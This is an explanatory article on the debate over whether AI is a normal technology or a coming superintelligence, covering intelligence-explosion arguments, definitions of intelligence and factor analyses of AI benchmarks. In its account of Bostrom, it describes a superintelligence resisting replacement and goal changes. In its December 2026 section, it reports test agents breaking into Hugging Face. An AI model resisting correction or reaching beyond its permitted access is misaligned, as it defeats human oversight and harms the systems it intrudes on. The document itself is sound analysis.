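# AI as a general-purpose technology or as a new kind of intelligence

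## What are the two views of AI, and where did they come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a contract, writing a program or proving a theorem. People who study it disagree about what kind of thing it is. On the normal-technology view, AI belongs with steam, electricity and computing. Its effects will be large but will take decades to arrive, and societies can manage them much as they managed those of earlier technologies. On the superintelligence view, AI may surpass people in nearly all cognitive work, perhaps quickly, in which case the record of earlier technologies is a poor guide. The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), traces the most urgent arguments about AI policy to this disagreement.

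A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the fields that adopt it. A superintelligence would be an AI system that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If each gain comes faster than the last, the loop becomes an intelligence explosion.

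Capability means what a system can do on a task under test conditions. Power means the ability to change one's environment, and it depends on tools, resources and position as well as capability. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shows why the two need separate words in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). If intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Donald Trump and Xi Jinping are among the most intelligent people alive, but no one pictures them when imagining a superintelligence.

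### From Good to Bostrom

The superintelligence view goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. The argument in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is short:

1. Suppose that someone builds an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
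3. So the ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still. An intelligence explosion follows and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Steps 1 to 3 are close to true by definition, so the argument depends mainly on step 4, which Good thought beyond question. Step 4 requires a premise that is not in the definition, that the machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. If each round added half as much as the one before, the total would never exceed twice the first gain, and there would be no explosion. Good also expected that designers would first have to understand more about the human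 brain or human thought, and much of the paper's abstract is about a theory of how the brain stores meaning and memory.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up the argument in 1993 in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. The word "singularity" came from John von Neumann, who had used it in conversation for a point beyond which accelerating technology would make human affairs unrecognisable. Vinge thought von Neumann still had "normal progress" in mind, whereas Vinge saw the creation of minds greater than human ones as the essence of the singularity. This is still roughly how the two views differ.

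The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He kept Good's idea about the last invention but replaced the term "ultraintelligence" with "superintelligence", as *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) recounts. *AI as IA* (2025) quotes his definition, which requires only performance far above the human level in virtually all domains of interest, however the system works and whether or not it has conscious experience. Bostrom used surveys to suggest that human-level machines would arrive by mid-century, and superintelligence perhaps soon after. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) objects that believers in the singularity may have been over-represented among the people surveyed.

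Bostrom's larger addition was to make Good's proviso about docility the main subject. His "orthogonality thesis", as *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains it, holds that a system's intelligence and its goals are independent. This contradicts an older tradition in ethics, going back to Kant, which held that a more rational being would also see more clearly what is right. If the thesis is correct, a superintelligence might pursue goals that are bad for people, and Bostrom argued that it would then stop them from replacing it or changing its preferences. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) places this claim at the centre of the case for extinction risk. On this reasoning, the makers have to get the goals right before they switch the system on.

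The current version is more definite about dates. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams breaks it into three predictions: within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans, and those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. Each prediction combines a claim about direction with one about speed, so a reader can accept the first and doubt the second. Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028 at 60 percent.

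### The critics of superintelligence

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly listed five assumptions behind the expectation that superhuman AI will arrive soon and found no evidence for any of them. Two of the assumptions were that intelligence can grow without limit and that enough of it would solve most human problems. Kelly still expected AI to surpass people in many respects, but in the form of various new and alien kinds of mind, none of them better than people at everything.

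In the same year François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued against the idea of an intelligence explosion, saying that intelligence is always part of a wider system and cannot grow alone. In a separate essay, *The Singularity is not coming*, he disputed the belief that science advances exponentially, because progress looked roughly linear in every field he knew.

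The psychologist Steven Pinker followed in 2018 with *We're told to fear robots*, an article for *Popular Science*. Pinker called intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", each good for particular problems, and concluded that once the fantasies are set aside AI "is like any other technology", which engineers develop step by step, test and adjust. He also argued that being smart is not the same as wanting something, so a clever machine need not want to dominate anyone. This is nearly the same as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, though Pinker used it to support the opposite view. If intelligence and goals are independent, nobody can assume that a superintelligence would be either hostile or kind. The remaining dispute is over how reliably engineers can choose its goals, and Pinker thought that ordinary testing would be enough to ensure this.

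Critics often call the superintelligence view mystical or something similar. Kelly compared it to a religious belief, and Pinker wrote of a "miraculous elixir". More recently, the computer scientist Cal Newport chose the title *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026). In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026), Amber Sinha objected to "broken metaphors" after President Trump urged the United Nations General Assembly to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

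Francois Chollet wrote that believers in an intelligence explosion credit intelligence with "almost supernatural" abilities to shape the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that this is a good description of how a human looks to a chimpanzee. He argued that someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner could not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. The machine would have looked like magic to them even though nothing about it is supernatural.

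That answers the charge of mysticism, but the example can also support the other view, because people in 1517 had the same brains as people in 2017. Narayanan, whose work comes next, uses almost the same comparison, a visitor from the ancient past, to argue that learning and tools limit human performance far more than biology does.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, turned these scattered objections into a general position in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it two weeks after the release of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years. Readers have treated the two as opposing views ever since.

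Narayanan and Kapoor say that their title is a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe present-day AI as a tool and say that thinking of it as a humanlike intelligence does not help anyone understand its effects on society. They predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because inventing AI methods, building products on them and getting people to adopt those products happen at different speeds. They also predict that people and organisations will stay in control even of AI far more advanced than that of 2025. Their prescription is to keep treating AI as a tool. For policy, this means reducing uncertainty and building resilience, that is, preparing society to absorb and recover from harms that nobody can foresee in detail. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be normal.

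The prediction could be wrong even if the description is right, because facts about the AI systems of 2025 establish little about those of 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor present the prediction as the median outcome, give no probabilities, and decline to predict what comes after it. They write that nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have predicted electricity or computers.

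A technology can be "normal" in this sense and still be important and hard to predict. The essay's second sentence compares AI to electricity and the internet. In a 2026 keynote to a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan compared its scale to that of the industrial revolution and said it was not a tool like a hammer or a toothbrush. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI companions and the delusions that some chatbot users develop surprised most observers, while the wave of AI election manipulation that many expected did not come.

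A third misreading is that Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to stop improving. Many readers warmed to their essay after the language model GPT-5 disappointed them in August 2025, but Narayanan and Kapoor told these readers they had misunderstood the argument, which is that effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep rising fast. Some readers have also objected to the word "normal". Ethan Zuckerman, writing in *Prospect*, was deeply sympathetic to the argument but worried by the word, and Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, called a 2026 talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"*.

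Defined this way, the thesis is hard to test against new results from AI labs. In the guide, its authors call it "almost tautological" to those who share it, and say that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of it. Elsewhere, though, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They also concede in a footnote that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. By 2026 the concession had become more prominent, and Narayanan told the conference that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some such discontinuity.

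### Four separate claims

People who argue that AI is normal tend to run four claims together:

- Intelligence is not one quantity.
- Self-improvement will not run away.
- The effects on society will be slow.
- Familiar regulation is enough.

Someone can accept that intelligence is many abilities and still expect runaway self-improvement, because the loop requires only a machine that excels at AI research. Kelly's catalogue of possible minds includes one that can create a greater mind, which can then create a still greater one. Someone can also doubt Kelly's case without expecting an intelligence explosion soon. The reply in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* calls the case unconvincing and says machines will almost certainly surpass people eventually, but foresees no singularity soon.

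AI could also improve itself and still change the world slowly. Narayanan now thinks that companies may achieve recursive self-improvement in the laboratory, though the phrase could mean anything from an automated search through small design changes to the replacement of every AI researcher in the world. A new medical treatment would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. Narayanan therefore treats self-improvement, humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence as four dimensions of progress, none of which implies another. Large jumps in capability can also happen without recursive self-improvement. In his reply, Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play the board game Go far better than any human after three days of playing against itself.

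Familiar regulation may not be enough even if AI's economic effects are slow. A person may believe that firms will need twenty years to reorganise around AI and also that one system, misused for a week, could do more damage than present rules allow for, since an attacker does not have to wait for the rest of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the two questions separately. They base their economic case on obstacles to adoption and their safety case on the feasibility of human control, and they say one can coherently accept either case without the other. They also warn that combining their view with that of *AI 2027* may be inconsistent. These claims are compatible because both of their cases assume that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Anyone who drops that assumption needs new arguments for both slow effects and human control.

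### AI systems in December 2026

The leading AI systems now work as agents that plan and carry out long tasks on a computer, alone or in large teams. They complete programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or longer, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. These systems are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that look similar or easier. They do worse at messy practical work, which 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* counts as one of the main remaining gaps. Researchers try to measure this ability with experiments such as a real café and a real shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and official paperwork. Narayanan's team compared models that three leading companies had released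 over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply, while reliability, which includes getting the same task right every time, had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

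## Is intelligence one quantity or a bundle of abilities?

People's abilities are more even than those of current AI systems. Someone who does well on a vocabulary test usually also does well at arithmetic and at puzzles that need neither words nor numbers. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904, and psychologists have found it repeatedly since. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), puts the correlation between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, at 0.72, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between the grip strengths of a person's two hands is only slightly higher, at 0.76.

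Correlations of this size leave room for large exceptions. Garry Kasparov, the former chess champion, scored 135 on an IQ test. Alexander thinks it is fair to emphasize either that someone who stood out only for chess was in the top one percent on a test of something else, or that the best chess player in the world probably had a lower IQ than some professors at the local university.

### How psychologists extract a general factor

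Spearman proposed that each test score has two ingredients: a general ability that all the tests draw on, which he called *g*, and a knack specific to that test. An invented example shows how to recover *g* from correlations. Suppose that a thousand people take four tests, with these results:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
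| Arithmetic | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Memory | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

If *g* is the only thing the tests have in common, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their correlations with *g*, which psychologists call loadings. Loadings can't be observed directly, but the correlations among three tests are enough to calculate them. Multiplying vocabulary's correlations with arithmetic and with puzzles, then dividing by the correlation between arithmetic and puzzles, cancels the other two loadings and leaves the square of vocabulary's loading. This is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so vocabulary's loading is 0.9. The same steps give 0.8 for arithmetic, 0.7 for puzzles and 0.6 for memory. As a check, puzzles and memory should correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and they do.

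Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the differences in its scores that *g* accounts for. Here the shares are 81, 64, 49 and 36 percent, an average of 57.5 percent, so one number per person accounts for more than half of the differences in their scores. Real tables never fit this neatly, so psychologists use factor analysis, a family of statistical methods that look for the loadings with the smallest errors. They usually find narrower factors as well, such as verbal and spatial ability, in a hierarchy with *g* at the top.

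### What explains the general factor?

We can't tell from the arithmetic what *g* is. Spearman thought it was a single common cause, something like a supply of mental energy. Researchers who hold modern versions of this idea look for properties of the whole brain. Alexander mentions brain size, which correlates with intelligence at only about 0.2, and the insulation of nerve fibres. He also mentions more ordinary causes such as schooling, nutrition and exposure to lead.

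In 1916 another psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed that the same correlations can arise without any common cause. A mind might consist of 10,000 small, unrelated elements, with each test drawing on a random sample of them. If vocabulary uses 8,100 elements and arithmetic 6,400, they share about 5,184 by chance. The correlation between two tests is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of the product of the two sample sizes, which here is 5,184 / 7,200 = 0.72. If puzzles use 4,900 elements and memory 3,600, this model reproduces the whole invented table exactly. A statistician who looked only at the table would find a strong general factor, even though this mind doesn't have one.

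Han van der Maas and colleagues offered a different explanation for why abilities correlate in 2006. In their model, abilities start out unrelated and help each other grow. A child with a larger vocabulary follows the arithmetic lesson better, and practice at arithmetic helps with puzzles, so the abilities correlate by adulthood even though they had no common cause at the start. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. They argue that most tests need some of the same control processes, such as holding information in mind and ignoring distractions, as well as processes specific to the task. A person whose attention fails halfway through a puzzle cannot make up for it with excellent spatial skill, so weak control processes lower scores on many tests.

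If abilities share a single common cause, as Spearman proposed, extra practice at arithmetic should not improve vocabulary, whereas on van der Maas's account the gain should gradually spread to other abilities. People who speak of giving a machine "more intelligence" usually picture something like Spearman's common cause, but human test scores alone do not establish that such a cause exists even in people.

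### Why *g* does not rank species or machines

The general factor describes differences among people, so it doesn't capture abilities that everyone has to the same degree. Almost anyone can pick out a cup on a cluttered table, so nearly everyone would get the same score on a test of this, leaving almost no variation to correlate with other scores. Yet engineers found human vision extremely hard to reproduce. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that a measure of intelligence without such abilities misses a large part of human cognition and much of what AI researchers have worked on.

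IQ scores are also limited because they always compare a person with some group of people, as the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence*. Early tests divided a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Today's tests fit scores to a bell curve with an average of 100. Neither method works for machines, some of which may perform many orders of magnitude better than others.

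A person who scores well on an IQ test has not usually trained only for that test, but a computer that scores well might consist only of programs for number series and shape puzzles. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wrote in 2017 that an algorithm could already beat most people on IQ tests, and he expected one to reach an IQ of 300, or whatever the maximum is, soon. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that such tests at best correlate with wider abilities in one species.

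The narrowness of the human sample also weakens an argument on the other side. In 2017 Chollet argued that if brains mattered most, people with extraordinary IQs would already have taken over the world. Yudkowsky replied for MIRI that people differ very little in their mental machinery. If a new mental faculty needed ten genes and half the population had each one, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for natural selection to build on. Complex faculties must therefore be nearly universal within a species, and we can learn little from the gap between an average person and Einstein about how capable a differently built mind could be.

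### Two formal definitions

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would fit any machine at all. They distilled dozens of earlier ones into the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then wrote it as a weighted sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

π is the agent, which can be any system that acts and receives rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, up to a maximum of 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit one has a weight of about one in a million. The sum includes every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

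Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because they wanted to reward agents for preferring simple explanations, as IQ tests do. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person says 10, even though a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Surprisingly, this weighting gives Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess, a lower score than a very basic program that records which actions have paid off, repeats the best one 90 percent of the time and acts at random otherwise. The program scores higher because it gains a little in many simple environments, while Deep Blue excels only at chess. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well a human would do.

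Nobody can compute this score exactly, because no method can find the shortest program in every case. The more serious difficulty is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, which Legg and Hutter call the "reference machine". Switching languages might shorten the description of one environment by ten bits and so multiply that environment's weight by about a thousand. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, but admitted that the switch can change which of two agents ranks higher and that they had no elegant solution. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) lists this dependence on language as one of two main problems with the measure. The other is that the score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

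Legg and Hutter's measure puts every agent on one scale. No score can exceed 1, because the weights add up to no more than 1 and so does the reward in each environment. AIXI, an ideal agent that no real computer could run, has the highest score. People can therefore think of intelligence as a single quantity without believing that it can grow forever. This limit does little to address worries about superintelligence, though, because a machine could improve enormously in complex environments while its score hardly changed.

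In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) instead measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He argues that developers can bring a system to any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying training data. With unlimited data, even a program that looks up the most similar past situation and copies the response could master any video game. A person's skill at chess is evidence of a wider ability to learn, because they had to learn the game, whereas a chess computer's skill is mainly evidence of its programmers' intelligence.

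Chollet's full definition averages over a chosen set of tasks and over the possible courses of training. Leaving out the probabilities, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Value is how much we care about the task. Priors are the useful information the system starts with, and experience is the new, useful information it receives in training. Generalisation difficulty, a number from 0 to 1, measures how far a good solution must differ from the simplest program that handles the training examples. Chollet illustrates it with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and the simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. This rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

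As an example of the whole formula, suppose two systems learn a task to the same skill level of 1. The task has a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both systems start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.4 and the second needs 0.9, so the first scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1 and the second scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5.

The two definitions differ most sharply on an old thought experiment, a gigantic look-up table that holds a good answer for every situation. Legg and Hutter accept that it would be highly intelligent and write that they "simply do not care" how it gets its results. Chollet would rate its intelligence near zero, because it had all its skill from the start and learned none. Legg and Hutter's definition seems more relevant to predicting whether a machine can take over an existing job, while Chollet's is more useful for predicting how the machine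 will cope when the job changes in a way nobody prepared it for.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. Chollet says that other definitions may be just as valid as his. He insists that any measure depends on which tasks are chosen, and he prefers tasks that matter to humans, whereas Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid human preferences altogether. Chollet is one of the best-known critics of the intelligence explosion, but his definition leaves room for superintelligence. He sees no reason in principle why humans should be the most efficient learners possible, and accepts that engineers might build systems with "intelligence beyond that of humans".

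Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about the long-term prospects of AI, also separates learning from doing in *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, published in AI Prospects. We call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do. An adult with a certain kind of amnesia may keep great expertise but learn nothing new. In people the two abilities normally go together, but AI developers can train a model in one place, then freeze it and run a million copies elsewhere. Drexler concludes that even superintelligent-level AI could be a pool of resources for people to direct, rather than a single being with its own plans. He grants that powerful agents are possible but thinks they add surprisingly little value. The spread of AI agents since then counts against his view of their value, but not against the distinction between learning and doing.

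### Is there such a thing as general intelligence?

Two years before he published his definition, Chollet argued that general intelligence does not exist. MIRI's reply quotes his main evidence, the no-free-lunch theorem, under which all problem-solving methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems.

Coin flips show why the theorem is true. Suppose that the eight possible sequences of three flips are equally likely and that the first two flips come up heads. Two sequences remain, one ending in heads and the other in tails, so a person who bets that the run will continue does as well as one who bets that it will end. The odds on the next flip would still be even after a thousand heads in a row, because a thousand heads and then a tail is as likely as a thousand and one heads.

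The theorem gives equal weight to every conceivable problem, including the vast majority that have no pattern. Nobody could learn anything in a world where all those problems were equally likely, but our world has regularities. The electron's charge does not change from one measurement to the next, and a coin that has landed heads a thousand times is almost certainly not fair. Chollet himself noted in 2019 that the tasks relevant to our universe are not spread evenly over all possible problems. The theorem still shows that every learner has to make some assumptions about the world.

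Yudkowsky ranked methods of prediction roughly by generality, based on the idea that some assumptions are more widely useful than others. The least general method is a rule that always gives a 73 percent chance of heads, which is perfect for one particular coin. Laplace's rule of succession is more general. It estimates the chance of heads as (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2), so after four heads and no tails the estimate is 5/6. The estimate will get close to 73 percent after a couple of hundred flips of the first coin, and the rule works equally well for a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time. But if a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on one-third heads and stops improving, while a person sees the pattern and predicts every flip. The most general method is an ideal one that would find any pattern a short program can produce, though no real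 computer could carry it out. Each method does nearly as well as the one below it on the problems that suit the lower method, and far better on other problems.

Chollet's other argument was that intelligence is situational. He wrote that an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus, and a human's in being human. A human brain in an octopus's body might never learn to use eight arms, and children who grow up without human company do not acquire language. He concluded that improving a system's brain alone could not make it much more intelligent, just as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt does not by itself increase output.

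Yudkowsky answered that humans, unlike octopuses, can walk on the Moon, which is nothing like the places where humans evolved. Even if the part of the brain that moves our limbs could never control eight arms, people could probably learn to steer an octopus-shaped robot from a control panel, as they have learned to steer cars and aeroplanes. As for children who grow up alone, human infants have always had people around them, so natural selection did not favour brains that could develop without them. Engineers might still build one, just as they build wheels, which animals never evolved. He asked critics to explain why their arguments would not equally prove that humans cannot be much more capable than chimpanzees, which also have bodies, surroundings and companions.

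This refutes the claim that situated intelligence cannot be far above ours, but it does not establish how quickly a machine could learn what people know. As evidence that learning can be fast, Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, which mastered Go in only three days. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can easily practise against itself millions of times. Someone learning to run a hospital ward cannot practise this way. Yudkowsky saw no sharp line between learning Go and learning to reason well, and asked anyone who did to say where it lay. Easily repeated practice with a reliable score may be a large part of what separates the two, though that makes the difference one of degree.

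Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind with Legg and others, had the same argument in December 2025. LeCun said in an interview that general intelligence does not exist, because human intelligence is highly specialised. Hassabis replied on social media that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that the no-free-lunch theorem means any finite system must specialise to some extent, but held that the brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun answered that they disagreed largely about vocabulary, and that being able to do something in principle is very different from doing it efficiently.

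LeCun had the stronger argument on this last point. An old laptop with unlimited time and storage could also compute anything computable, but nobody would call it a general intelligence for that reason. Kevin Kelly had already objected in 2017 that all computers are equivalent only if one ignores time and memory, which often limit what a computer can do in practice. But LeCun's premise does not support doubts that machines can surpass people. If humans are specialists who handle most possible problems badly, a machine has more room to do better.

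### Can a mind surpass another without a scale?

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence cannot be ranked on a single scale. If it could, he says, biologists could order animals such as a squirrel, an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla from least to most intelligent, and they cannot. A squirrel, for example, remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do. Kelly adds that designers always face trade-offs, so a mind meant to do everything will do each task worse than a specialist. Similarly, machines have surpassed human muscles in every respect over the past 200 years, but no single machine can beat an average person at everything that person's body can do.

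Trade-offs apply within a fixed budget. A present-day phone takes better pictures than an early digital camera and does sums faster than an old pocket calculator, because its makers had far better components. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while a data centre uses millions of times as much. The comparison with muscles also suggests, although Kelly does not say so, that a collection of specialised AI systems might replace most human mental work, whether or not anyone called it a superintelligence. Engines replaced most human and animal muscle in farming, transport and industry, even though no single engine could do everything.

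Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more careful case against a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many goals and environments, and no correct way to weigh them. They write that one formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible formula would give a very different figure. They also point out that a curve of exponentially growing intelligence needs a single scale for its vertical axis.

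Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence", meaning that its strengths and weaknesses combine differently than they do in people. Other writers call such a mixture of superhuman and subhuman performance a jagged profile. Image-recognition programs, for example, can mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle after changes to the picture that no person would notice. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the programs understand nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on one kind of test does not prove wide ability.

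They therefore expect that people will probably keep an advantage in some areas for as long as AI differs from us in design, so an AI that outperforms us at virtually everything is unlikely. This conclusion goes further than their argument supports. A different design is a good reason to expect AI's abilities to be uneven, but even the weakest of them could still be above the human level.

Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) parodied this kind of inference in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a paper dated April Fools' Day. They "prove" that no machine can be larger than a human, though they concede in a footnote that lamp posts exceed human size "in narrow dimensions". They argue that "human-level largeness" has no meaning because it could refer to height, volume, weight or perhaps the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. Any future machine will therefore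 be larger on some measures and smaller on others. They also argue that humans already possess "universal largeness", since they can stand on chairs or on one another's shoulders.

The joke works because everyone knows that a cargo ship is larger than a person by any sensible measure, even though size has no single definition. It leaves open whether future AI will be more like the ship or the lamp post. Believers in superintelligence can accept the critics' premise, and some openly do. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a page titled *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* that begins with "No". The page adds that animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, yet there is still a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees. Astral Codex Ten adds that people do not beat chimpanzees at every mental task, only at enough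 of them.

An invented example shows when a ranking needs a scale. Three AI systems do the work of a small office, and their manager records how often each one succeeds:

| | Drafting letters | Fixing software | Planning schedules |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| System B | 80% | 60% | 65% |
| System C | 60% | 95% | 75% |

System A beats system B at every task, so A has the higher average however the manager weights the tasks. Alexander's example is that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, whether the test is boxing, wrestling or lifting weights. Whether Tyson is stronger than the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger depends on the test. Similarly, whether A or C has the higher average depends on the weights. With equal weights, A leads by 80 to about 77. If fixing software counts for 60 percent and the other tasks for 20 percent each, C leads by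 84 to 80.

The manager still had to choose which tasks to list. B might be best at a task nobody thought of, such as calming an angry customer. The definition of superintelligence does not require a single scale, but it involves the same kind of choice. It covers "nearly all" cognitive tasks, so someone has to decide which exceptions are small enough to ignore.

Like A and C, people and the AI systems of December 2026 are each better at some things. Whether AI is already "smarter than humans" therefore depends on which tasks count and how much weight each one gets. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, fewer choices of weights will put people ahead. How evenly this happens depends on whether AI abilities tend to improve together. Researchers have begun to study this by applying factor analysis to the scores of AI models.

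## Do the abilities of AI systems rise together?

To find out, researchers use the same kind of table as psychologists, but with AI models instead of people and benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) instead of mental tests. The more the models specialise, the less of the variation in the table a single number per model explains.

The usual method is principal component analysis. A computer looks for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. This sum is the first component, and later components capture what it leaves over. When all pairs of benchmarks correlate equally, the first component's share of the variation is

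(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

where K is the number of benchmarks and r is the correlation. Five benchmarks that correlate at 0.7 give (1 + 4 × 0.7) / 5 = 76 percent. Five unrelated benchmarks still give 20 percent, so a share means little without the number of benchmarks. Some researchers use factor analysis instead, as psychologists do to find *g*. It allows for the quirks of individual tests, so its shares are not strictly comparable with those from principal components.

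### The first studies of language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors. Comprehension explained 33 percent of the variation in scores, the basic skill of predicting text 31 percent, and reasoning 17 percent. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, so improving one ability may sometimes damage another. But 29 models is a small sample, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards.

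Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found evidence of a single strong factor in a much larger sample, using the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. They expected four groups of abilities resembling human ones, but the statistical model with those groups failed. In the statistical model that worked, a general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people.

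However, the tests may have been too similar. Nine of the 12 came from the same collection of exam questions, none measured spatial ability, and scores on European and American history correlated at 0.97. Ilić and Gignac chose not to call the factor general intelligence, and they left open whether it reflects intelligence or just acquired knowledge.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks to predict how models would perform. The first principal component captured nearly 80 percent of the variation in scores, and the first three together captured about 97 percent. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. Ruan and colleagues then fitted a curve from these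 components to scores on tests of AI agents, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. The curve accurately predicted the score of the much stronger GPT-4. Agent scores depended heavily on programming ability, not just on a model's overall average.

The pattern also appears in newer data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks, and a single factor explains 75 percent of the variation in scores.

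### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines dozens of benchmarks into one score for each model. Its index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 should score 12 percent, one with 150 should score 50 percent, and one with 160 should score 88 percent. A computer estimates the capabilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit all the scores. Scores from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one show how much harder the new one is, so the index can compare models that have no benchmarks in common.

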